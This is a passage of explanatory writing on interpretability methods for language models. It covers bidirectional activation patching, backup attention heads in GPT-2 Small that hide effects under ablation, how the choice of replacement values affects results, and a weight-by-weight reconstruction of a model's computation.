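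The deadline can also depend on which prompt provides the restored state. In the retrained GPT-2 models, changing "uncle" back to "brother" at a single position had much less effect than the reverse patch. Curth and colleagues suggest that later positions attended more to "uncle" than to "brother", so the influence of "uncle" had already spread and one patch couldn't remove it. Testing in only one direction could therefore place the deadline too early or too late. The difference between directions disappeared in stories with more varied relationships.

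Redundancy can hide dependence from patching too. If either of two copies of a result is enough, corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings back the answer, so running the test both ways can reveal such copies. Some components also become more active when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which this compensation hid about 70% of the effect of removing a component.

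*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well a search can find backup components in GPT-2 Small, using eight attention heads that earlier research had identified as backups. When the experimenters removed one head at a time, the backups ranked near the bottom for importance. The ranking separated them from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed the three main heads, the score rose to 0.94. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that the values used to replace a component's output, such as zeros or an average, also affect which components seem important.

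Patterns like those of Li and colleagues can only identify algorithms that researchers have thought of, and an algorithm they haven't considered could produce the same pattern. Saparov and colleagues avoided this by reconstructing the computation for each input without assuming an algorithm. They changed one attention weight at a time in the last layer and kept those that affected the answer, then worked back through the earlier layers. For each important weight, they patched parts of the input to find what it depended on. The resulting graph can contain a chain that nobody predicted, but it can also omit real links, because they had to choose how large an effect counts as important and because changing one weight at a time misses any link whose role another can fill.
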